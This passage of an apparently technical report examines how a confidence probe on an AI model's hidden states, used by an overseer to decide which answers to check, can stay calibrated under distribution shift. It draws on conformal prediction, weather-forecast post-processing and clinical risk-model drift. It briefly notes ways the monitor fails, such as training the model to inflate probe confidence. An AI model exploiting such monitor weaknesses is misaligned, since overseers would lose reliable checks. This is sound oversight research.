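Complete reversals may be rare, so Garg and colleagues also give an example in which both worlds are ordinary. A simple version uses a probe that outputs only two confidence values, 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the probe gave each value to half the answers in the source data, and both values were accurate. In the new data, it gives 0.8 to 65% of the answers.

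If this is covariate shift, both confidences are still accurate and the model gets $0.65\times0.8+0.35\times0.2=59\%$ of the questions right. But label shift fits equally well. In the source data, 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones got a confidence of 0.8, so if 75% of the new answers were right, 65% of them would also get 0.8. In that case, the confidences should be 0.92 instead of 0.8 and 0.43 instead of 0.2. Someone who assumes the wrong shift will either leave a miscalibrated probe uncorrected or apply a correction that makes a calibrated probe less accurate.

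Unlabelled data can refute an assumption. If 90% of the new answers had scored 0.8, label shift would be impossible, because under label shift only 80% would score 0.8 even if every answer were right. Unlabelled data can also show that the inputs have changed, which is a reason to check some answers. Finding no change in the inputs proves little, as the tax example shows.

Either of the standard assumptions would let the overseer recalibrate for the new conditions. Under covariate shift, the overseer can reweight the old checked answers by $p_T(h)/p_S(h)$ so that they resemble the new ones, as long as the source data contain every kind of hidden state that appears in the target. Under label shift, the overseer can reweight them by the ratio of base rates.

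Another option is to assume that something observable tracks correctness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calibrates confidence to the chance that a second sampled answer would agree with the first, which requires no answer key. The paper proves that the calibration error for correctness is at most the calibration error for agreement plus the average gap between agreement and correctness at each confidence level. The method controls only the first term. If the model repeats the old tax rule every time, its answers agree perfectly in both worlds.

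Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating a model's accuracy on new data. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source answers above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data. The share of new answers above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data. Across many image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Familiar shifts evidently have some regularity that a method can exploit. But a good estimate for a whole batch doesn't show which individual confidences are right, and Garg and colleagues point out that their method must also fail on some shifts.

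### Calibration across domains and groups

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes that, before any shift occurs, developers require calibration in each of several training domains, not just on the pooled data. In the paper's example, a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 chance of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on features whose relationship to illness differs between hospitals, even though the pooled rate matches the prediction.

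A probe that is calibrated separately in history and in chemistry is also calibrated on any mixture of the two, as long as the distribution within each subject stays the same. Answers given the same confidence are correct at that rate in each subject, and therefore in the mixture. Guaranteeing calibration in unseen domains requires much stronger conditions. Wald and colleagues prove that calibration can carry over for linear classifiers of normally distributed features, some of which are "spurious", meaning that their relation to the outcome varies by domain. If there are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains are varied enough, a classifier calibrated in all of them must give the spurious features zero weight. Such a classifier is calibrated in every domain of that kind.

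Developers training a probe rarely have more than a few dozen question sets, but the theorem would require more than 2,000 training domains if 1,000 of the numbers in a hidden state were spurious. It also assumes the same base rate in every domain and excludes cases like the reversed tax law, in which the domain affects correctness directly. Still, Wald and colleagues found that training for calibration across domains improved performance on unseen domains in several image and text datasets, so the approach may be useful well outside the conditions of the proof.

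Domains are usually separate, but an answer can belong to many groups at once, such as answers to chemistry questions, to long questions and to questions containing a number. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines a predictor as multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a tolerance $\alpha$, on every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. The paper's algorithm repeatedly finds a group on which the predictions are miscalibrated and corrects them there, which need not increase the squared error.

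The collection can't include every possible group, because one such group is the set of answers that turned out to be wrong, and only a perfect predictor would be calibrated on it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to groups that a limited computation can recognise from the input and that make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. In their simplest bound, the number of labelled examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups but with $1/\gamma^6$, so halving the minimum share multiplies the bound by 64. They improve on this bound, but including small groups still greatly increases the number of examples needed.

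Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connect multicalibration to covariate shift. Let $c(h)$ be the predictor's confidence and let $w(h)=p_T(h)/p_S(h)$ be the weight that turns the source mix into the target mix. If $p(y\mid h)$ is unchanged, then

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(h)\,(y-c(h))\big]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[y-c(h)\big].$$

The left side is an average over a weighted group in the source data. If the developer makes this average small for a large class of weights, average confidence will match accuracy in every target that one of those weights describes, including targets nobody has seen yet.

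Kim and colleagues tested this by using data from one American health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another. Mortality was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. A standard prediction method, the random forest, missed the target's rate by 1.1 percentage points, and the multicalibrated version missed it by 0.5. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the errors were 6.0 and 1.8 points. In a second experiment, on voting, a version that used decision trees to define its groups had considerable errors when the shift took a different form. The choice of groups is therefore an assumption about future shifts. The guarantee covers a population's average, not the accuracy of each confidence level within it.

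### Guarantees that use outcomes as they arrive

Much stronger guarantees are possible when the forecaster learns the outcome after each forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which can choose any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who follows a deterministic rule loses, because Nature can prevent the event whenever the forecast is 50% or more and make it occur whenever the forecast is lower. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

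A forecaster who may choose among forecasts at random can bring forecasts and observed frequencies arbitrarily close over time, whatever strategy Nature uses. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy, including any randomness in it, could stay nearly calibrated by computing the probability of the next outcome and rounding it to a nearby fraction. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that the forecaster has a randomised strategy that does well without knowledge of Nature's strategy. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the error of such methods shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ forecasts, and in general no method can do better.

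This guarantee holds under any distribution shift because it assumes nothing about the data. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) therefore argues for judging forecasters by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

They also show how to gain calibration without losing a forecaster's expertise. When a probe gives 0.9, the procedure reports the share of earlier answers marked 0.9 that were right. In the long run, its Brier score is at least as good as the one the probe would get if someone relabelled its scale with hindsight. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that when someone acts on each forecast as if it were true, the calibration error, measured in that person's payoffs, equals their regret. Regret is the amount they could have gained by treating each forecast value differently. A calibrated sequence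 therefore leaves no regret in the long run, whatever losses the person assigns to errors and checks, provided those losses are bounded.

All of this requires knowing whether answers were correct. An overseer who accepts an answer without reading it doesn't find out, so they would have to check a random sample of accepted answers and wait longer for the guarantee to take effect.

Conformal prediction controls an error rate directly. It usually produces a set of candidate answers, such as "B or D", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The same reasoning can set a threshold for accepting answers. Suppose we sort 99 wrong answers by the probe's confidence and place the threshold at the 95th from the bottom. If a new wrong answer is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of all 100 answers is equally likely, it has the same chance of taking any of the 100 ranks.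 Five of those ranks are above the threshold, so the new answer has a 5% chance of landing there, however poor the probe is.

That 5% is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, which differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose half of all right answers clear the threshold. With a base rate of 0.94, meaning 94% of all answers are right, only 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a base rate of 0.5, 9% of them are wrong, although the conformal guarantee still holds.

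New tasks can break exchangeability. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to the hidden states of models that control robots, and used a related statistical method to limit both false alarms and missed failures. Both limits held in every run that the method certified on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified runs.

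Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace exchangeability with feedback. Their method aims for an error rate $\alpha$ but builds each prediction set with an adjustable rate $\alpha_t$, which it updates after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Since $\alpha_t$ can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1, misses and hits must balance at the target rate. For any data whatever, the error rate over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

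$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

In tests on share prices, the adaptive method kept its error rate near 10% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while a version with a fixed $\alpha_t$ did not.

### Long-run averages and single answers

With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and Gibbs and Candès's step size, the bound is $181/T$. It still allows an error rate of 28% after 1,000 answers and 12% after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between too small and too large. A commercial model may be replaced before the average settles. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that adjusts to the size of the shift and also bounds errors over shorter periods, but these bounds still apply only to the average over each period.

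An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of question. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the rate is 10%, but those 100 could be all the answers about drug doses. A method can even meet a 10% error target by listing every candidate answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over the stream as a weaker guarantee than the one exchangeability provides. But the guarantee from exchangeability is also only an average, taken over the cases that might have come next, so it doesn't protect the drug-dose questions either.

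Foster and Vohra also note that calibration guarantees forecasts will be consistent with outcomes over the long run, but doesn't guarantee that the next forecast is any good. A method that has been too confident for a month can restore its average by being too cautious the next month, but the extra checks this causes don't undo the errors the overseer accepted in the first.

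## The operating record of weather forecasting

The strongest calibration guarantees need an outcome for every forecast. Weather services have these outcomes because they can compare today's forecast with tomorrow's rainfall and temperature. They also upgrade their forecasting models regularly, so their records show what happens to a statistical correction when the model it corrects changes.

### Biased models and narrow ensembles

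A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and uses the equations of physics to compute how temperature, wind, pressure and moisture change in each one. A box has a single value for each quantity, which may be inaccurate for a particular place inside it. If the ground in a box averages 300 metres higher than a valley weather station, the model's temperature may be two or three degrees too low for that station, because air cools with height. The model must also approximate clouds and other processes smaller than a box. Many of the resulting errors recur, so meteorologists can estimate them from past forecasts and subtract them.

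Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow quickly, so weather services run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and the share of runs with rain is a rough probability of rain. Ensembles are usually too narrow, so the weather falls outside their range too often. Varying the starting conditions captures only part of the uncertainty, because the runs share most of the model's faults. Repeated samples from a language model have the same weakness.

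*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) measured how often observations fell within the range of a five-run ensemble from the University of Washington, which forecast the weather in the Pacific Northwest 48 hours ahead. An observation can fall below all five runs, above all five, or in one of the four gaps between them. If these six positions were equally likely, observations would fall within the range of the runs 66.7% of the time. They did so 53.9% of the time for sea-level pressure and only 28.7% of the time for temperature.

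### Model Output Statistics

Meteorologists were correcting single model runs long before ensembles became routine. In 1972 Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined Model Output Statistics (MOS) as a statistical relationship between the weather to be predicted and the variables that a numerical model forecasts. For one station and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), the meteorologist collects past model outputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and the weather $y$ that followed, and fits a linear regression:

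$$\hat y=a+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k.$$

When the model next runs, its new outputs go into the same equation. If $y$ is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, the result is a probability of rain. The inputs can include any variable the model computes, so MOS can also predict things the model doesn't forecast, such as visibility, according to lecture notes from the University of Maryland. According to NOAA's *What is MOS?*, the US weather agency's current equations also use earlier observations and data on local geography and climate.

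A probe works in much the same way, but meteorologists know what their inputs mean. If humidity has a large weight in a MOS equation, they can ask whether that makes physical sense. Nobody can readily do that for the 800th number in a hidden state.

Fitting each station separately matters because biases differ from place to place. A valley station may need three degrees added and a summit station three degrees subtracted, and a single equation fitted to both might correct neither. However, separate fitting leaves fewer observations for each equation.

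The method soon entered daily use. Dallavalle (2020), a retired supervisor in the US weather service, reports that in January 1972 MOS rain probabilities for the contiguous United States replaced those that forecasters at the National Meteorological Center had made by judgement.

### Ensemble regression

An ordinary regression has the same error variance every day, although some days are harder to forecast than others. Gneiting and colleagues let the variance depend on how much the ensemble's runs disagree. Their method is ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. In its simplest form, it takes the ensemble's mean $\bar x$ and variance $S^2$ and forecasts a normal distribution:

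$$y\sim\mathcal N\left(a+b\bar x,\;c+dS^2\right).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the bias. The constant $c$ adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, and $d$ sets the weight of the ensemble's spread. If the spread is a poor predictor of the size of the error, the fitted $d$ is close to zero and the variance is nearly the same every day. The runs of the Washington ensemble took their starting conditions from different weather centres, so Gneiting and colleagues gave each run its own $b$. Using only the ensemble mean made the scores up to 7% worse.

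They refitted the coefficients for every forecast day on the 40 most recent days with data, choosing the values that minimised the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(t)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $t$. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{y\le t\}\right)^2dt,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le t\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $t$ and 0 otherwise. At each $t$, the squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome is at most $t$. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold. Lower is better, and the units are those of the forecast, such as degrees.

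For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral has an exact solution. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ as the standard normal distribution function and density, it is

$$\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

Suppose the forecast mean is 10°C and the temperature turns out to be 13°C. A forecast with a standard deviation of 2°C scores 2.0, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5°C scores 2.7, where lower is better. A single-value forecast of 10°C scores 3, the absolute error. If the temperature is exactly 10°C, the narrower distribution scores 0.12 and the wider one 0.47. The score therefore rewards confidence only when the forecast is close. Like the Brier score, it is proper.

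Gneiting and colleagues also tried fitting by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the logarithmic score. The resulting temperature intervals were too wide. Those meant to contain 66.7% of observations contained 72.7%, compared with 68.6% for intervals fitted by minimising the CRPS. The logarithmic score penalises large misses so heavily that a few of them widen every fitted forecast.

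The test of the method covered 39 days between April and June 2000. The intervals below should contain 66.7% of observations. The climatological forecast uses only the range of pressures observed during the previous 40 days, and not the weather model.

| Forecast | Observations inside interval | Average interval width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (millibars): climatological | 67.0% | 11.83 | 3.32 |
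| Pressure: raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 |
| Pressure: ensemble with bias removed | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| Pressure: EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 |
| Temperature (degrees): raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Temperature: ensemble with bias removed | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 |
| Temperature: EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 |

EMOS lowered the CRPS by 14% for pressure and 22% for temperature compared with the raw ensemble. Correcting only the bias made the pressure intervals less reliable because it pulled the runs closer together. The climatological forecast had almost perfect coverage, but its intervals were two and a half times as wide as those of EMOS.

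In 28% of the pressure forecasts, the EMOS interval was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble. For Hope Airport in British Columbia, for example, the five runs ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the EMOS interval was 1007.3 to 1011.9.

The trial covered only 39 days in one region, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) later compared several ways of calibrating its own ensemble and got the best results from EMOS for every weather variable it tested.

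A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits poorly when half of the runs predict that a cold front will pass before noon and half predict after. Bayesian model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues proposed in 2005, puts a separate distribution around each corrected run and averages them, giving more weight to runs that have recently performed well, so the result can have two peaks. Gneiting and colleagues thought this flexibility would make little difference with five runs but more with larger ensembles.

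### How reliable rain forecasts became

Forecasters across the United States have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965, a programme that Winkler and Murphy (1975) describe in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. The forecasters consulted model output and adjusted it using their judgement. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental results that forecasters could produce well-calibrated probabilities of this kind.

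Not all forecasters are well calibrated, and some are reliable on only part of the scale. In one collection of human rain forecasts, those between 70% and 90% were quite reliable, but rain followed 47% of the forecasts of 30%. It also rained after 5% of the forecasts of 0% and stayed dry after 6% of the forecasts of 100%. An overseer who breaks even at a 5% chance of error would lose, on average, by acting on those forecasts of 100%.

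Reliability can also vary with lead time, so Bickel and Kim (2008) analysed each lead time separately when they verified The Weather Channel's rain probabilities. A probe likewise needs separate calibration checks for short and long tasks, since good calibration on one-line answers could hide poor calibration on reports.

Weather services also publish measures of their own performance. The US Weather Prediction Center (WPC) posts monthly Brier scores for its rain probabilities three to seven days ahead, along with the percentage improvement over MOS and how often its forecasters beat MOS. These comparisons show whether the human forecasters add anything to MOS, an automatic correction that costs almost nothing to run.

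### When the model or the climate changes

A fitted correction describes the errors of one version of a model. If the old version was two degrees too cold and an upgrade fixes this, the old correction still adds two degrees, making the forecast too warm. Refitting on a short window of recent days quickly removes the old version's data, but coefficients fitted on a few days are noisy. Gneiting and colleagues tried windows from 19 to 62 days for pressure forecasts. Errors fell sharply as the window lengthened to 30 days, stayed about level until 45 and then rose slowly, probably because the model's biases change with the seasons.

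In *Remember the past* (2020), Lang, Lerch and colleagues tested this trade-off across a real upgrade. In March 2016 ECMWF refined the grid of its ensemble. This changed the height of the ground in the model, which was likely to change its temperature biases. The researchers corrected temperature forecasts made 12 to 72 hours ahead for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. One method used only the latest 40 days of data. Another added the 81 days around the same date in each of the four previous years, for up to 364 days in all. A third fitted smooth seasonal curves to four years of data.

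Both methods that used several years of data improved the CRPS by a median of about 3% to 5% compared with the 40-day window. They stayed ahead in the plains and foothills even just after the upgrade, when most or all of their data came from the old version. The 40-day window adapted to the upgrade within weeks, but its coefficients fluctuated so much that it still did worse.

In the Alps, however, the multi-year methods lost their advantage in the two years after the upgrade and regained it once their training data included the new version. A change in ground height presumably matters most in the mountains. An average over all 15 stations would have hidden the harm from using old data. Lang and colleagues chose this upgrade because they expected its effect on temperature to be especially large, and they warn that other upgrades may behave differently.

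Forecast corrections work better with a shorter memory when conditions change more sharply. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) examined power forecasts over a period that included a lockdown. The best memory length was much shorter during the lockdown than at other times, and no single length was best throughout. Its method runs corrections with several memory lengths at once and gives more weight to those with the smallest recent errors.

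Weather services can also avoid the trade-off by creating new training data. They run the upgraded model from the recorded starting conditions of past dates and compare the results with the weather that followed. These reruns, called reforecasts, provide years of matched forecasts and observations for a model that may be only weeks old, including rare events that a 40-day window would almost certainly miss. Hamill and colleagues did much to establish the use of reforecasts. They require a lot of computation. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019) reports that ECMWF and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds every week.

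Demaeyer and Vannitsem look for a cheaper way. Their correction multiplies the forecast by $\beta$ and adds $\alpha$, where

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y},\qquad \alpha=\langle x\rangle-\beta\langle y\rangle.$$

Here $\langle x\rangle$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real weather, and $\langle y\rangle$ and $\sigma_y$ are those of the forecasts. An upgrade changes only $\langle y\rangle$ and $\sigma_y$. Demaeyer and Vannitsem treat the upgrade as a small known change to the model's equations and calculate its effect on these two numbers from runs of the old model, which avoids rerunning the new one. In a simplified atmosphere with altered friction or an altered temperature gradient, this repaired the correction for forecasts up to four days ahead, beyond which the correction itself was no longer useful. The approach is still a proof of concept and depends on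 the change being small.

A change in climate can bias forecasts even if the forecasting model stays the same. The US Climate Prediction Center issues long-range outlooks that give the chance of unusually warm, cold, wet or dry conditions, and in the 1990s it defined "unusual" relative to the climate of 1961 to 1990. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found strong cool and dry biases in the outlooks, because those years were warmer and wetter than the reference period. The outlooks had very low skill at every lead time, but the temperature outlooks still had resolution, meaning that events given higher probabilities happened more often. This is close to label shift, so a new intercept would have corrected much of the error.

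### Rare extremes

Daily outcomes provide little evidence about rare events. If a service gives a 1% chance of flooding on 300 occasions, it should expect three floods. If the true chance is 2%, the expected number is six, but luck alone could easily account for a difference that small. People also tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which is a separate problem.

Judging forecasters only on extreme events can favor the worse one, a problem Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call the forecaster's dilemma, in a paper of that name. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts, making them far too high nearly all the time. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5%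 of outcomes, the extremist had the smaller average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains why a calibrated forecast looks too mild in such a comparison. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a financial crisis each year and one year in ten has a crisis, the forecasts are calibrated. But people investigating after the crisis see only a forecast of 10%. The same bias would affect a company that reviews its probe only after an accepted error has caused trouble, and that review would favor a probe that gives low confidence to everything.

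Grouping cases by the forecast, as a calibration check does, avoids this bias. Lerch and colleagues also recommend weighted scores. One version of the CRPS puts a weight $w(t)$ inside the integral:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(t)\left(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{y\le t\}\right)^2dt.$$

With $w(t)=1$ above 35°C and 0 below, the score measures only how well forecasts predict extreme heat. It still includes every day, so it penalises a forecaster who predicts 40°C on a day that reaches 25°C. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) applies threshold weighting to rain forecasts from an AI model and a high-resolution physics-based model. Because extreme events are rare, the comparison may stay uncertain for years even with weighting.

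### Correcting AI weather models

AI weather models learn from past weather, whereas older models solve the equations of physics. Several AI models now match or beat the older ones on common measures, but their forecasts still need correction. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) notes that ensembles from both kinds of model often have systematic errors and poor calibration, and it lists ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) among the most widely used corrections.

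In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025), Trotta, Johnson and colleagues took the correction software that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology already used for physics-based models and applied it unchanged to ECMWF's AI model. For each grid point and lead time, the software subtracts the average bias of the previous 30 days. It then sorts past probabilities into seven bins and moves each towards the frequency observed in its bin. They compared forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind speed with observations at 569 stations over about 16 weeks of 2024, a period that did not include summer.

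The AI model gained about as much accuracy as the physics-based models, in some cases equal to a few extra days of useful forecast, and its calibrated probabilities were about as reliable. Adding it to a blend of the two physics-based forecasts improved the blend, even where the AI model was the less accurate component. Some bias remained and drifted at longer forecast ranges. Trotta and colleagues suggest that feedback delay may be the reason, because the latest outcome available for correcting a ten-day forecast is ten days older than the weather being forecast.

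A correction fitted to outcomes evidently doesn't depend on how the model works inside, as long as the model's errors recur. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) applied a form of EMOS to wind forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble for its first five months of operation, July to November 2025. NOAA (2026) explained to users in April that the main American system, the National Blend of Models, also calibrates each input model on recent results and gives more weight to those that have lately done better. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) describes an upgrade in May that greatly expanded the system's probabilistic forecasts.

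Whether AI models also predict extremes better is less clear. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds that they do for record-breaking heat. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that studies define extremes differently, and that some score only forecasts for times when an extreme occurred, which favours forecasters who overpredict extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a weighted form of the CRPS to compare three AI models with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast.

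### How far the comparison with probes holds

The weather forecasting record is good evidence that probabilities can stay reliable through repeated model changes if someone keeps refitting them to new outcomes. It is much weaker evidence that a probe would stay reliable if developers fit it once and then left it alone, because weather services keep refitting their probabilities.

Forecasters can refit so often because outcomes are plentiful. Forecasts from the Washington ensemble could be checked against 16,015 pressure observations in 102 days, or about 157 a day. An overseer who checks ten randomly chosen answers a day has 400 after 40 days. If 95% of them are right, the margin of error is about two percentage points, which is small enough to notice a fall to 90%. But if the answers are spread evenly over ten subjects, the margin within each subject is about seven points. An overseer could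 pool similar subjects or keep older results, and Lang and colleagues' findings suggest that older results are often worth keeping. However, older results can still mislead in the subject that an update changed most, as they did for weather forecasts in the Alps.

The temperature recorded at Innsbruck on a given day in 2014 is also the same whichever model forecasts it, so a weather service can reuse it in every reforecast. A probe, however, predicts whether a particular model's answer is right. After an update, developers can give the new model the old questions and record its hidden states, but somebody must mark its new answers. This takes little work with an answer key or a set of software tests, so developers have little excuse for skipping it. For legal advice or a research report, they must pay an expert again to do the marking.

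Weather forecasters have obvious baselines to beat, such as the long-run frequency of rain for a given place and month, or model output statistics (MOS). The nearest equivalent for a probe is the model's accuracy on each kind of question, but an overseer may not know this for new work. Developers can at least compare the probe with the model's stated confidence on the same answers, and a probe that does no better isn't worth the trouble of obtaining hidden states.

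A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, and a gauge records the result whatever the forecast was. Lerch and colleagues mention that a sales forecast, by contrast, may influence which products a company develops and advertises. A probe's confidence doesn't change an answer the model has already written, but it affects which answers get checked. Without random checks of accepted answers, the data for refitting the probe would include no answers with confidence above the overseer's threshold. Developers can also distort the probe's confidence more directly by training the model to raise it, which may change the model's hidden states without improving its answers.

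## The operating record of clinical risk models

A clinical risk model estimates the chance that a patient will die, develop a complication or benefit from a treatment. Researchers fit it to the records of past patients, and clinicians may then use it for years to decide whom to treat or watch closely. Many of these models are logistic regressions, as the simplest probes are, but they take inputs such as age and blood test results. Weather services keep refitting their corrections, whereas developers of clinical models have traditionally assumed that a model remains usable indefinitely once someone has tested it, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Clinical models therefore provide better evidence than weather forecasts of what happens to a model's probabilities when nobody updates it.

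### Calibration fades before ranking does

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) fitted seven models to 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals. Each model predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. The methods included logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network. Davis and colleagues then tested the unchanged models on the next nine years of admissions.

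Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that seven models for predicting kidney injury in hospital patients all kept their discrimination, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overestimated the risk. Kidney injury had become rarer, falling from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, although patients were older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. If only the base rate had changed, a predicted risk of 20% should have become about 17%.

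The overestimates grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, Davis (2017) matched these differences to particular changes. Overprediction grew in every model as the event rate fell. The differences between methods coincided with changes in how strongly the predictors were related to kidney injury. In the mortality models, a changing mix of patients did less harm to the random forest, the neural network and a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. A possible reason, from the theory of covariate shift, is that a model that is nearly right for every kind of patient stays nearly right when the mix changes.

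Flexible models are not generally safer. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025), a review of medical forecasting, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed better calibrated over time than random forests and other tree-based models. But the same review cites a model of deaths among dialysis patients where logistic regression was badly miscalibrated. The choice of method matters, but it is not enough to predict how a model will drift.

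EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is a more extreme case. Researchers tested it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so its overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the predictions while care was improving. Someone watching only the model's inputs and outputs would have thought heart surgery was becoming more dangerous.

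These errors correspond to a probe becoming too cautious, which is the safer kind of drift for an overseer, but a probe could also drift toward too little caution.

Models also rank patients less reliably in new places than these records suggest. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the development data to 0.64 on new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The paper also describes a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients matched for characteristics such as age and pain, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched for the type of scanner and the urgency of the order. Most of the network's apparent ability to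 detect fractures came from circumstances that might differ at another hospital.

### Four levels of calibration

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four levels of calibration. Each level in this table implies the ones above it.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate |
| Weak | Logistic recalibration would change nothing: its intercept is 0 and its slope is 1 |
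| Moderate | Among patients given a risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and likewise for every other value |
| Strong | The risk is right for every combination of predictor values |

Weak calibration can still mislead an overseer. Suppose a probe assigns confidences of 0.96, 0.5 and 0.04 to three groups of 1,000 answers, of which 93%, 56% and 1% are correct, respectively. The errors balance, so the recalibration intercept is exactly 0 and the slope is exactly 1. But an overseer who needs 95% accuracy would accept the first group, and repairing its errors would take an average of 14 minutes per accepted answer, while checking would have taken ten.

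Moderate calibration prevents this. If answers are right as often as their confidence values indicate, those above the overseer's threshold are right more often than the threshold requires, so accepting them all is better than checking them all. Decisions about individual answers therefore need moderate calibration, at least for confidence values near and above the threshold. The confidence value can still be wrong for a particular answer, since answers marked 0.96 could be right 90% of the time in chemistry and 99% in history. Only strong calibration would remove every such difference, and *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) calls that goal utopian.

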